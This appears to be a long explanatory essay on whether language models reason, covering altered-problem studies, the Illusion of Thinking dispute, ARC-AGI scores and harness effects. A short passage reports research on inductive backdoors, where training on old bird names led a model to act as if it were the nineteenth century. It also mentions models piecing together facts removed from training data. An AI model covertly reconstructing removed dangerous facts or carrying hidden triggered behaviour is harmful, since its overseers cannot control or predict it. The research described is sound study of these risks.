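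A subtler argument, which Millière and Buckner attribute to Stoljar and Zhang (2025), starts from the claim that a model's evidence is all about words. The probability of the word "bananas" implies nothing about bananas. Anything that thinks must be at least roughly rational, and it wouldn't be rational to draw conclusions about fruit from facts about words. So if an LLM thinks at all, it thinks only about words. But a person's evidence about bananas is also indirect, since it arrives through patterns of light on the retina, yet people can think about bananas. Whether an LLM can do the same depends on whether the trained model's internal states represent the fruit, which its training data alone can't settle.

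A negative answer can also follow from how reasoning is defined. The philosopher Paul Boghossian holds that a person makes an inference only if they take their premises to support their conclusion. On this view, if LLMs have no beliefs, they cannot take premises to support a conclusion, so they do not reason, however many problems they solve. Many philosophers and cognitive scientists reject this requirement because it would also rule out unconscious reasoning and animal reasoning. Less demanding accounts require only that a system move from one representation to another by a general procedure that is sensitive to their structure. Millière and Buckner think the case that LLMs reason is tenuous on the demanding accounts. They find increasing evidence that transformers can meet the less demanding standard in principle, although perhaps not that current LLMs meet it in practice.

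## Do language models generalise beyond what they were trained on?

Experiments can help show whether current models reason by a general procedure or only interpolate between examples in their training data. The usual method is to alter a problem that models solve well. Some researchers change only the surface, such as the names and numbers in a word problem. Others keep the surface but change one rule or detail so that the familiar answer becomes wrong. A model that uses the problem's structure should do about as well on the new version, while one that relies on pattern matching should do worse, and its mistakes should often be correct answers to the original problem.

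This assumes that the altered problem is no harder than the original. If it is longer, more confusing or impossible to solve, a lower score tells us little about how the model works. The best-known dispute over these experiments was largely about that assumption.

### Familiar tasks with a changed rule

In base 9, you carry when a column reaches nine instead of ten. So 27 + 62, which is 89 in base 10, is 100 in base 9. Seven and two make nine, so you write 0 and carry 1, and with the carried 1 the next column also comes to nine. Anyone who understands carrying can do this with a little care, but people rarely write base-9 sums, so a model's training data will contain few of them.

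*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested models on eleven tasks with changed rules, including addition in base 9, Python code with lists numbered from one instead of zero, and chess with the knights and bishops swapped. The researchers also asked simple questions to check whether a model had taken in the new rule. GPT-4 added two-digit numbers almost perfectly in base 10 but made many mistakes in base 9. It did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, although the procedure is the same in all of them. It still usually did better than chance on the altered tasks. The researchers concluded that the models had some general skill but also relied on procedures that worked only under the usual conditions.

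In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to decode a simple cipher that shifts each letter along the alphabet. GPT-4 got 51% right when the hidden message was a likely sequence of words and only 13% when it was an unlikely one, though the decoding steps are identical. In 2024 the group repeated the test on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which scored much higher but still did better when the message was likely.

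For *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 school maths problems into templates and filled them with new names and numbers. Scores varied with the numbers used, and most models did somewhat worse than on the originals. Scores fell much more when the researchers added an irrelevant sentence. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, since small kiwis still count. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, subtracted the five and answered 185. Subtracting the five suggests a habit from school problems, in which nearly every number belongs in the calculation. Irrelevant sentences like this one cut accuracy by up to 65%, though by less than a fifth for o1-preview, a stronger reasoning model.

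Developers have since replaced all of these models several times, so the scores are out of date. But models from 2025 still showed a gap on a close relative of the base-9 test. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) found that three reasoning models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek's R1, were worse at adding binary numbers, which use only 0 and 1, than at adding decimal numbers. Raju and Netrapalli think that models make errors when they have to pick out the right token from many similar ones. A long binary number is an extreme case of that, so the models may do worse on binary addition even if they are familiar with the rule.

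### Facts that work in only one direction

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that language models trained on a fact stated in one direction often fail to infer it in the other. A model that learns that Anna is the director of a certain film may be unable to name the director of that film. The researchers gave GPT-3 and Llama models further training on invented facts that put a person's name first and a description second. Afterwards the models could supply the description when given the name, but when given the description, they were no more likely to produce the right name than a random one. GPT-4 had a similar weakness with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time.

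The way models learn probably explains this. Training adjusts the weights to make the description more probable after the name, without making the name more probable after the description. Similarly, a paper telephone directory is sorted by name, so it is little help to someone who has only a number.

However, when the prompt included the fact that Anna directed the film, the same models had no trouble saying who the film's director was. So they can handle the logic of "is", but have trouble applying it to facts from training. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared the two situations directly in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025). Models generally drew reversals and simple syllogisms more reliably from facts in the prompt than from facts in further training. The gap narrowed when the researchers had a model write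 out inferences from the facts and added those to the training data.

### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, another group at Apple, including several of the *GSM-Symbolic* researchers, published the most widely discussed experiment of this kind, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). To avoid contamination and control difficulty exactly, they used four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules.

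- **Tower of Hanoi:** A stack of disks sits on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The solver moves the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one.
- **Checker Jumping:** Red and blue checkers have to swap sides along a line with a single empty space, by sliding forward or jumping over one checker of the other colour.
- **River Crossing:** Actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with somebody else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.
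- **Blocks World:** The solver rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

The group tested reasoning models, including R1, OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and compared some of them with counterparts that answer without a long chain of thought. A program checked every move. On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, but both kinds scored close to zero on large ones.

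Accuracy fell steeply, starting at seven or eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi, about four checkers of each colour in Checker Jumping, and only three pairs in River Crossing. Near those sizes, the reasoning models also began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. When Shojaee and colleagues put the solution procedure for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, the models failed at about the same size as before. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise, and many commentators took the study as proof that such models do not reason.

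### The objections

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a short comment largely written by Anthropic's Claude Opus, was the first reply to attract notice. Its most damaging point was that Apple's group had set River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution, and had marked every attempt as a failure. Apple's group dropped these cases in a revised version of the study, and pointed out that most models had already failed at three pairs, which can cross in 11 moves.

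Lawsen also argued that the models reached their output limits. Each move in the Tower of Hanoi takes about ten tokens, so 12 disks need about 41,000 tokens and 13 need about 82,000, which exceeds the 64,000-token limit of some of the models. But this can't explain failures at eight disks, where the full list of moves takes about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen accepted this, and argued instead that models often cut a long list short before they reach the limit. One model's output said it would stop there "to avoid making this too long".

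Models do run out of space, but a model that merely stopped early would leave a correct list with the end missing. Apple's group found that the first wrong move came at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks, and usually within the first 100 of 1,023 moves with ten. These lists contained illegal moves, so lack of space was not the main problem. The group also removed puzzles with more than 12 disks from the revised study.

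Lawsen then asked several models for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. The models nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. The program can be very short, because the puzzle has a neat solution. To move n disks from the first peg to the third, move the top n − 1 disks to the middle peg, move the largest disk across, and then move the n − 1 disks on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves,

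M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1

which gives 1, 3, 7, 15 and in general 2ⁿ − 1. A model that writes this program has represented the structure of the puzzle in some form. But the program also appears in countless textbooks, as Shojaee and colleagues pointed out, so the model could be reciting it. They compared the use of tools here to a student who wants software to do the integrals in a maths exam. The comparison is fair if the question is about the model alone. If the question is about an agent that can write and run programs, the student's software is part of what is under test.

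### The reruns

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, ten times for each setting. To avoid long outputs, they asked for only a few moves of the Tower of Hanoi at a time and started each request from the position the last one had reached. The model still failed consistently with about eight or more disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, and often moved disks back and forth endlessly.

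The results for River Crossing were very different. When the researchers set only solvable puzzles, the model reliably solved even one with 100 pairs and a boat for four. A boat that size allows a simple routine in which two pairs cross and one pair comes back. Every actor stays with their own agent throughout, so the routine never breaks the safety rule, and it gets 100 pairs across in 197 trips. The hard cases were four and five pairs with a boat for three, where this routine is impossible and few sequences of moves work.

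The model also had little difficulty with the smallest puzzles, which use a boat for two, including the three-pair puzzle that had defeated most of Apple's models. That failure had been the best evidence in the original study, because the solution is too short for a lack of space to explain it. It now looks like a weakness of particular models. Apple's group had suggested that models may have failed because larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web and so rarely appeared in training. This would be a real failure to generalise, though a more limited one than their study's title suggests.

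### How small errors add up

The Tower of Hanoi results need a different explanation, since the failures persisted when the outputs were short. One possibility is that the models know what to do and occasionally slip. Suppose that a model gets each move right with probability p, whatever happened on the other moves. The probability of getting all M moves right is then

p × p × … × p = pᴹ

Solving the puzzle with ten disks takes 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 moves. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time has about a 36% chance (0.999¹⁰²³) of making no mistakes. The table shows how this chance changes with the number of disks.

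| Accuracy per move | 5 disks (31 moves) | 8 disks (255 moves) | 10 disks (1,023 moves) | 12 disks (4,095 moves) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 73% | 8% | 0.003% | almost 0% |
| 99.9% | 97% | 77% | 36% | 2% |
| 99.99% | 99.7% | 97% | 90% | 66% |

In the top row, a model solves most five-disk puzzles but almost no eight-disk ones. It is exactly as good at choosing a move in the large puzzle as in the small one, and its score falls only because each extra disk doubles the number of chances to make a mistake. A person who knew the method perfectly would probably make a mistake somewhere too if they had to write out 1,023 moves by hand.

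So a collapse in the score doesn't by itself show whether a model is reasoning, since a model with no grasp of the puzzle would also fail at large sizes. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, ran nine puzzles on six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, and again found that scores fell sharply beyond a certain size, often by more than 50%. They had proposed in advance that real algorithmic reasoning should decline gradually, and that an abrupt fall would point to pattern matching. But their description of the Tower of Hanoi includes the formula above, which they note leads to a sharp collapse. By that formula, a model that used a flawless method but had a small error rate in carrying it out would fail their test.

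The formula is itself too simple. A wrong but legal move in the Tower of Hanoi can be put right later, and Apple's group accepted solutions that took more moves than necessary. Errors also tend not to be independent. Raju and Netrapalli found that a constant, independent chance of error fits the behaviour of real models badly. In their account, small inaccuracies in the attention mechanism build up over a long text, and the model writes a wrong token when the total crosses a threshold. Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers, r for the amount of noise and q for the number of directions in which the model can plausibly go wrong. When q is 2, it reduces to

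accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(r × c²))

where c is the length of the task. If this model solves half of all tasks at a certain length, it solves 94% at half that length and 16% at twice the length. With independent errors the figures would be 71% and 25%. Accumulating noise therefore produces a longer run of good scores and then a steeper fall, which looks even more like a sudden loss of ability.

To test this on the Tower of Hanoi, Raju and Netrapalli shuffled the disks' labels, so that a memorised list of moves would be useless, and gave the models a rule that says which disk to move. For move 12, for example, you write 12 in binary as 1100, where the last 1 is third from the right, so you move the third-smallest disk. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew, following their curve. Since the rule left almost nothing to work out, they concluded that the cause was accumulated error,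 not a failure of reasoning. This also explains Apple's finding that supplying the procedure doesn't help, because a model that makes mistakes while carrying out a method gains little from being given the method again.

A good fit doesn't prove the mechanism, and the curve failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, where the model's errors were erratic. When the prompt forced it to follow one method, its errors fitted the curve, so it may have used different methods for numbers of different lengths when left to choose. If so, a strong reasoning model in 2025 either had no single general procedure for addition or didn't use one consistently. Apple's group had seen something similar with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes went wrong before move 50 with 12 disks but got past move 100 with 10. Accumulated error doesn't obviously explain that, since the early moves are no harder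 in the larger puzzle.

*LEAD* (2026), a study of the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, has models write down the new position after every move, so researchers can tell whether a model's first mistake was choosing the wrong move or losing track of the disks after choosing the right one. The Apple study's scores count both as the same failure.

### Riddles without the trick

An altered riddle avoids the problem of length because its answer is only a few words. In the original riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because Sunday is the name of his horse. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) changes the ending so that he rides out on Monday. This version still sounds like a riddle, but there is nothing to explain, because Monday is the day after Sunday.

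They wrote 30 such pairs and asked nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each question ten times. They also asked 100 adults at Princeton University six questions each. The models did well on the real riddles and badly on the altered ones, while people did the reverse.

| | Real riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models, average | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |
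| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |

The models averaged about 68% across both kinds of question and the people about 66%, so reporting only the overall score would have made them look alike.

In 90.8% of their wrong answers to altered riddles, the models had looked for a trick. The researchers also checked for memorisation by giving the models the first 40% of each original riddle and asking for the rest. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost word for word. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version. This is hard to explain unless models often retrieve the old answer. For these questions, the criticism that models are pattern matching seems largely correct.

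The result has limits. The researchers report that they ran no model in its thinking mode, and their prompt asked for one definite answer with a one-sentence explanation. The models therefore had little chance to draft an answer, check it against the question and revise it, which training for reasoning encourages. The comparison with people is also uneven, because the researchers excluded answers from people who already knew a riddle, whereas many of the models had memorised the riddles. People who had memorised the original riddle might well give the horse's name too.

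Gemini 3.1 Pro is an exception. It had memorised as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 but treated only about 3% of the altered ones as trick questions. A model can evidently memorise the familiar answer and still detect that the question has changed. Without another altered test, nobody outside Google can easily tell whether this came from a more general ability or from training on similar trick questions.

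A stranger failure of the same type involves Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues presented in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They further trained a Llama model on more than ten million choices that people had made in 160 psychology experiments, and it became good at predicting such choices. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) replaced the description of an experiment with an instruction to choose option A. A system that understood the instruction would have chosen A every time. Centaur often still gave the answers that people had given in the original experiment, which suggests that it had picked up cues in the format of the questions and did not need the instructions. This counts strongly against Centaur as a model of how people think. It is weaker evidence about language models in general, because Centaur was further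 trained only to predict people's choices, which may have made it less likely than other models to follow instructions.

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys many results like these. It distinguishes three kinds of failure: those that come from the design and training of language models, weaknesses in particular fields, and poor robustness, where a model does well until somebody makes a minor change. Reordering the options, rewording a question without changing its meaning or adding an irrelevant detail can alter the answer. For example, GPT-4 often failed tests of whether a model can work out what somebody else believes. Newer models such as GPT-4o and o1-mini pass many of the standard versions, but simple variations still cause them to make mistakes.

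The survey is good evidence that brittleness is not limited to one test. But it can't show how common the failures are, because it collects failures and leaves out the alterations that models handled without trouble, and many of its examples come from models that are now old. Song and colleagues say they do not aim to settle whether models reason as people do. Altered problems are also designed to stay close to a familiar original, unlike the puzzles in ARC-AGI, a test in which the solver has to discover the rules.

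### Inference from scattered facts

All of these experiments look for failures of generalisation. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) looked for a kind of success that no one would expect from pattern matching. They gave models further training on statements of the distances between known cities and a place identified only by a code name, such as City 50337. They then asked the models which city it was, with none of the distances in the prompt.

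Each training example gave the distance between the unknown city and only one known city, which was not enough to identify the unknown one. One distance places it somewhere on a circle around the known city, a second usually leaves two possible points, and a third determines which is right. The models could nevertheless often say that the city was Paris and answer further questions about it, such as what people eat there. In other experiments, models shown only the results of single coin tosses could say that the coin was biased, and models shown only pairs of inputs and outputs could write down the function that connected them.

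The researchers were interested in safety, because a model might piece together a dangerous fact from hints in other documents even if developers remove it from the training data. They found the ability unreliable, especially in smaller models and for more complicated structures. The models already knew a great deal about Paris, including its distances from other cities, so the task was to recognise a known place from indirect evidence, which is still an inference. The improved version of LOOK-UP, which estimates values between its entries, could fill in a missing distance but could not report which city the distances belonged to.

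Later work found the same ability in other settings. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues trained models on choices between gambles in which the right answer was always the riskier one. The data never mentioned risk as a trait. When asked to describe themselves, the models used words such as "bold" and gave themselves high scores for taking risks. This shows that a model can put into words a pattern that its training data showed only through examples, though it isn't good evidence of self-awareness in any rich sense.

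Models also miss some simple inferences. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *The Two-Hop Curse*, taught models invented facts in separate documents, such as who a person's spouse was and where that spouse was born. The models did no better than chance when they had to say immediately where the person's spouse was born, but they often succeeded when they could write out the intermediate step. So the same type of training that let a model identify Paris from hundreds of distances did not let models combine two facts without writing out that step. It is not yet clear why the first is possible and the second so difficult.

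Generalisation can also go further than intended. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues trained a model to use outdated names for bird species. The model then sometimes answered questions unrelated to birds as if it were the nineteenth century, and it named the electric telegraph as a major recent invention. It had connected the bird names with a period in history and applied that period to other subjects. The model generalised beyond its training examples, but to a conclusion that the data did not require and that most people would have rejected.

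## Can AI systems work out an unfamiliar task without instructions?

Researchers also test whether a system can learn something new by setting tasks that, unlike altered riddles, are not based on familiar ones. The best-known example is the ARC-AGI series of tests, which grew out of the work of the AI researcher François Chollet.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) objected that AI researchers were measuring skill at particular tasks, such as board games, and treating it as intelligence. Developers can increase a system's skill as much as they like by building in knowledge or adding training data. Adding entries to LOOK-UP, the program with a table of falling distances, could raise its score without making it any better at learning. Chollet proposed defining intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. If two systems become equally good at the same range of tasks, the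 one that needed less built-in knowledge and less experience counts as more intelligent.

One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about this definition, doubts that intelligence in the everyday sense is just efficient learning, but finds it hard to deny that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence. The tests are relevant here even if only that weaker claim is true, because people who say that computers only analyse usually expect a computer to be unable to do a task without being shown how.

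### A grid puzzle

ARC-AGI-1, Chollet's original test, consists of puzzles on grids of coloured squares. Each puzzle gives a few examples of one grid turning into another, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles rely only on basic ideas, such as objects, symmetry, and inside and outside.

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, describe a simple puzzle in the same format. The input is a row of coloured squares and the output is a single square. Language models usually receive the colours as digits, so suppose that the examples are:

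- 2 5 8 → 5
- 9 4 1 → 4

In both examples, the output comes from the middle of the row, so the answer for the new row, 3 6 7, is 6. The second example rules out another possible rule, that the output is always the same colour.

Most ARC puzzles are harder than this. The winning program in a 2020 competition solved about 20% of a private set of puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did badly until developers began training them to reason. In late 2024 a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 88% at its high-effort setting, while people averaged 64% on a somewhat easier set.

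ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. Its puzzles combine several rules and take people about five minutes instead of 30 seconds. In May 2025 o3 scored about 3%. By July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, scored more than 90%, according to the newsletter writer Alberto in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 90.4% the same month, according to *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* on the news site The Decoder.

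### A game without instructions

In both of these tests, the solver knows what it has to do and has all the evidence from the start. Neither is true in ARC-AGI-3. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, runs the tests, and its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small games, each with several levels. A player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The prompt states that the model is playing a game and that its goal is to win, but doesn't explain the rules or what counts as winning.

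For example, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, list some of the rules of a game known only as BP35. A player might discover them like this:

1. The player presses left, and one shape moves one cell to the left. This is probably the piece that the player controls.
2. The player presses left again with a solid block in the way, and the piece stays where it is. Blocks are obstacles.
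3. The piece reaches a place with nothing above it and moves up without an upward key press. In this game, things can fall upwards.
4. The player clicks on a green block and it disappears. If it was holding the piece in place, the piece now falls into the gap.

The player can now plan a route by removing blocks in the right order, but still has to guess where the piece should go. Liu and colleagues recorded one person who guessed that an object in BP35 was a teleport pipe like those in the Mario games, tried it, and gave up the idea when nothing happened. The guess was an abduction, and trying the object was an experiment to test it. Later levels add rules or combine earlier ones. Liu and colleagues counted 354 rules in the 25 public games, or about 14 per game.

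A player is unlikely to get far by luck. Under the designers' standard, someone pressing keys at random should solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries. The standard was looser for the first level, which serves as a tutorial.

### Scores on ARC-AGI-3

The score depends on how many actions the player needs. For each level that a system completes,

level score = (h / a)²

where a is the number of actions the system took and h is the number taken by a fairly good person playing for the first time. If a person needs 10 actions, a system that needs 20 scores 25% and one that needs 100 scores 1%. Thinking doesn't count as an action. Levels that the system doesn't complete score zero, later levels count for more, and there is a cap on the credit for beating people.

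So a system that scores 25% may have solved every game, but with twice as many actions as a person. The foundation's statement that people can solve 100% of the games means only that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI estimated in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

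The foundation itself ran the tests in this table, on 55 games that it keeps private.

| Date | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.16% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

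The first score comes from the foundation's April revision. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that the best score at the launch in March was 0.37%, for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. In October 2026, Liu and colleagues wrote that the public games were close to exhausted as a test, because models in well-designed harnesses now solve nearly all of them.

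### One model, two harnesses

Astra's two scores are from the same day, and they differ because the two harnesses let the model retain different information. OpenAI had complained about this in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol did badly. The official harness discarded the private reasoning that the model wrote before each move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but without that reasoning it had to work out the game again at every turn.

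The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Each grid has 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the record could hold at most about 42 grids. People take around 50 actions to complete one level of a public game.

OpenAI ran Sol on the public games with two of its ordinary settings switched on. One keeps Sol's private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, and the public games are easier than the private ones, but the settings gave Sol no hints about the games.

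Chollet accepted much of this. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he allows general settings available to every customer, but not harnesses built for the test. Researchers at Duke University had shown why such harnesses are a problem. With their harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but it scored 0% on another, BP35, with or without it. The researchers had probably done much of the work in the first game themselves.

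ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* now reports results from both types of setup. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that a model chooses to keep, whereas the Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness at maximum reasoning effort. With the adapter, it scored 99.9% at high effort and 96.7% with reasoning effort set to "none". The last result is surprising because there should have been little hidden reasoning to preserve. Compaction may have mattered more than the preserved reasoning.

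The 99.9% score came from Astra together with its memory. The trained model alone doesn't explain it, because the same model scored 62.7% with a poorer memory. But the headline of the technology site TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* goes too far. The adapter contains no information about the games, so it cannot have worked out their rules. It lets Astra keep what it has worked out. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move, and had only their own notes to go on, would probably need more moves too.

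This distinction matters when comparing models. Many reports, including one by TNW, compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses. The fair comparison is between 62.7% and 7.8%. But the distinction hardly matters for the claim that no computer can work out an unfamiliar task, because Astra and its harness are both software.

### Training on similar puzzles

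A stronger reason for doubt is that developers may have produced the skill by training models on huge numbers of similar puzzles, as Chollet described. A company can have a model invent grid puzzles, solve them, check the solutions with a program and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, almost any new puzzle will be close to one the model has trained on. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and 2, whether or not anyone intended it. As evidence, it cites a passage in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think treated 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC puzzles use that colour code, but the prompt mentioned neither the code nor ARC. This strongly suggests that the model's training data included ARC puzzles, though it doesn't show how much the model's score depended on them.

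The foundation tried to prevent this in ARC-AGI-3 by making the private games different in kind from the public ones. That makes training on similar games less useful, but a model might still benefit from practice at exploring unfamiliar games. The Decoder points out that Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format became public and has not explained the model's gain. ARC Prize attributes the gain to better reasoning.

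On Witness, a separate private test created by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, which suggests that it recognised them. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks these results are consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on similar games, but his test can't show what data Anthropic used. The same doubt applies to Astra. A perfect score on more games of the same type wouldn't remove it, so a new type of game would be a better check.

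### Actions and money

By one measure, Astra is now more efficient than ordinary people. With the adapter and maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the median person who completed the level on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected a successful AI to need many more actions than people, and says this remains true only of systems that try everything.

The 99.9% run cost far more per game than the human testers did. It cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid its testers roughly $12.78 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. But prices change quickly, and Chollet's definition is about prior knowledge and experience, not money.

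By that definition, counting actions leaves out a lot, because it measures only the experience a player gains within the game. Astra had already been trained on an enormous amount of text, while an adult has decades of experience handling objects and perhaps years of playing video games. Nobody has a good way to put these on one scale, so although Astra's result shows that it learns these games from very little experience of them, it doesn't show that Astra is more intelligent than people in Chollet's sense.

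### Do models find the intended rule?

A correct answer can also come from the wrong rule. Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute has studied this problem. Mitchell is a computer scientist whom Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) introduces as a critic of current methods for measuring machine cognition. In the group's 2025 study, Beger and colleagues gave three models 480 puzzles from ConceptARC, a collection of simple ARC-type puzzles about ideas such as "above and below". They asked the models for the rule as well as the answer, and compared the rules with those that people had given.

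For the puzzle about the middle square, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 gave a rule that amounts to sorting the rarest numbers and taking the second smallest. In each row above, every number appears once, so the rule takes the second smallest number in the row. In 2 5 8 that is 5, in 9 4 1 it is 4, and in 3 6 7 it is 6, which is the middle square each time. But if the row were 6 1 4, the middle square would be 1 and Claude's rule would give 4. The numbers are only labels for colours, so their size should not matter.

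OpenAI's o3 got about as many answers right as people did, but about 27% of its correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% for people. The stated rules matched the answers in over 90% of the cases that Beger and colleagues checked, so they are reasonable evidence of how the models worked. The comparison with people is not quite fair, though, because the models saw digits and the people saw colours. People who saw only digits might have looked for patterns in them too. When the models received pictures instead, they often stated the intended rule but got the answer wrong. For example, o3 stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29%.

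These models are now old, but Mitchell's group has since given newer ones harder tests. If you understand a rule, you should be able to use it in several ways. So in *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) asked models to write a program for the rule, judge whether five examples followed it, invent an example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output to an input. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 84–89% of ARC-AGI-1's public training puzzles in the usual way. But the study's five models passed all five new tasks on only 21–58% of those puzzles, and on 1–8% of 50 new puzzles the group wrote.

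Some of this drop is arithmetic, as with long lists of moves in the Tower of Hanoi, since an 85% chance of passing each task could mean only a 44% chance of passing all five. The models also mostly ran at low reasoning effort, and the group didn't test how people do on all five tasks. Beger and colleagues emphasise that when a model had written a correct program but failed another task, its answer usually contradicted the program, but that would be true of nearly any wrong answer. Failing the other tasks after stating the rule correctly does count against the models, though they did each task in a separate conversation and couldn't look back at their program.

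Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, tried another approach in November, with ten test grids for each of 1,600 new puzzles. They tested only models whose weights are public, which are generally weaker than the leading ones. The best, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. A model with a 63% chance on every grid, regardless of the puzzle, would get all ten right only about 1% of the time, so the models evidently have a reliable rule for some puzzles and a poor or unreliable one for many others.

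A system is less likely to succeed with a false rule in ARC-AGI-3, because later levels combine the earlier rules in new ways. Astra's notes also recorded the positions of objects, the effects of the controls and the order of its planned moves. In one test with programming tools, Astra wrote a program to model the patrols in a maze game and another to check its predictions against what happened. This is good evidence of understanding on both the model-based and ability-based accounts, at least for the system that includes those tools.

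Liu and colleagues recorded 64 people thinking aloud as they played these games and compared the recordings with the written reasoning of models in several harnesses. Both people and models used analogies with familiar games, tested guesses and corrected most of their mistaken beliefs about the rules. People more often explored with no particular guess in mind. They also more often worked with a rough idea, such as that an enemy follows you, where a model might record the exact coordinates of the enemy's route. Rough descriptions appeared in half of the human recordings and 14% of the successful model records, but people talking as they play may leave out details they know. The researchers included only people who had succeeded, and GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the labelling, so small differences may not mean much.

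## Can AI systems solve research problems nobody has solved?

Unlike puzzles such as those in ARC-AGI, whose designers know the answers, open research problems have no known solutions, so a model that solves one can't have copied the solution from its training data. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom give another reason to test models on such problems: success directly measures whether AI can push a field forward.

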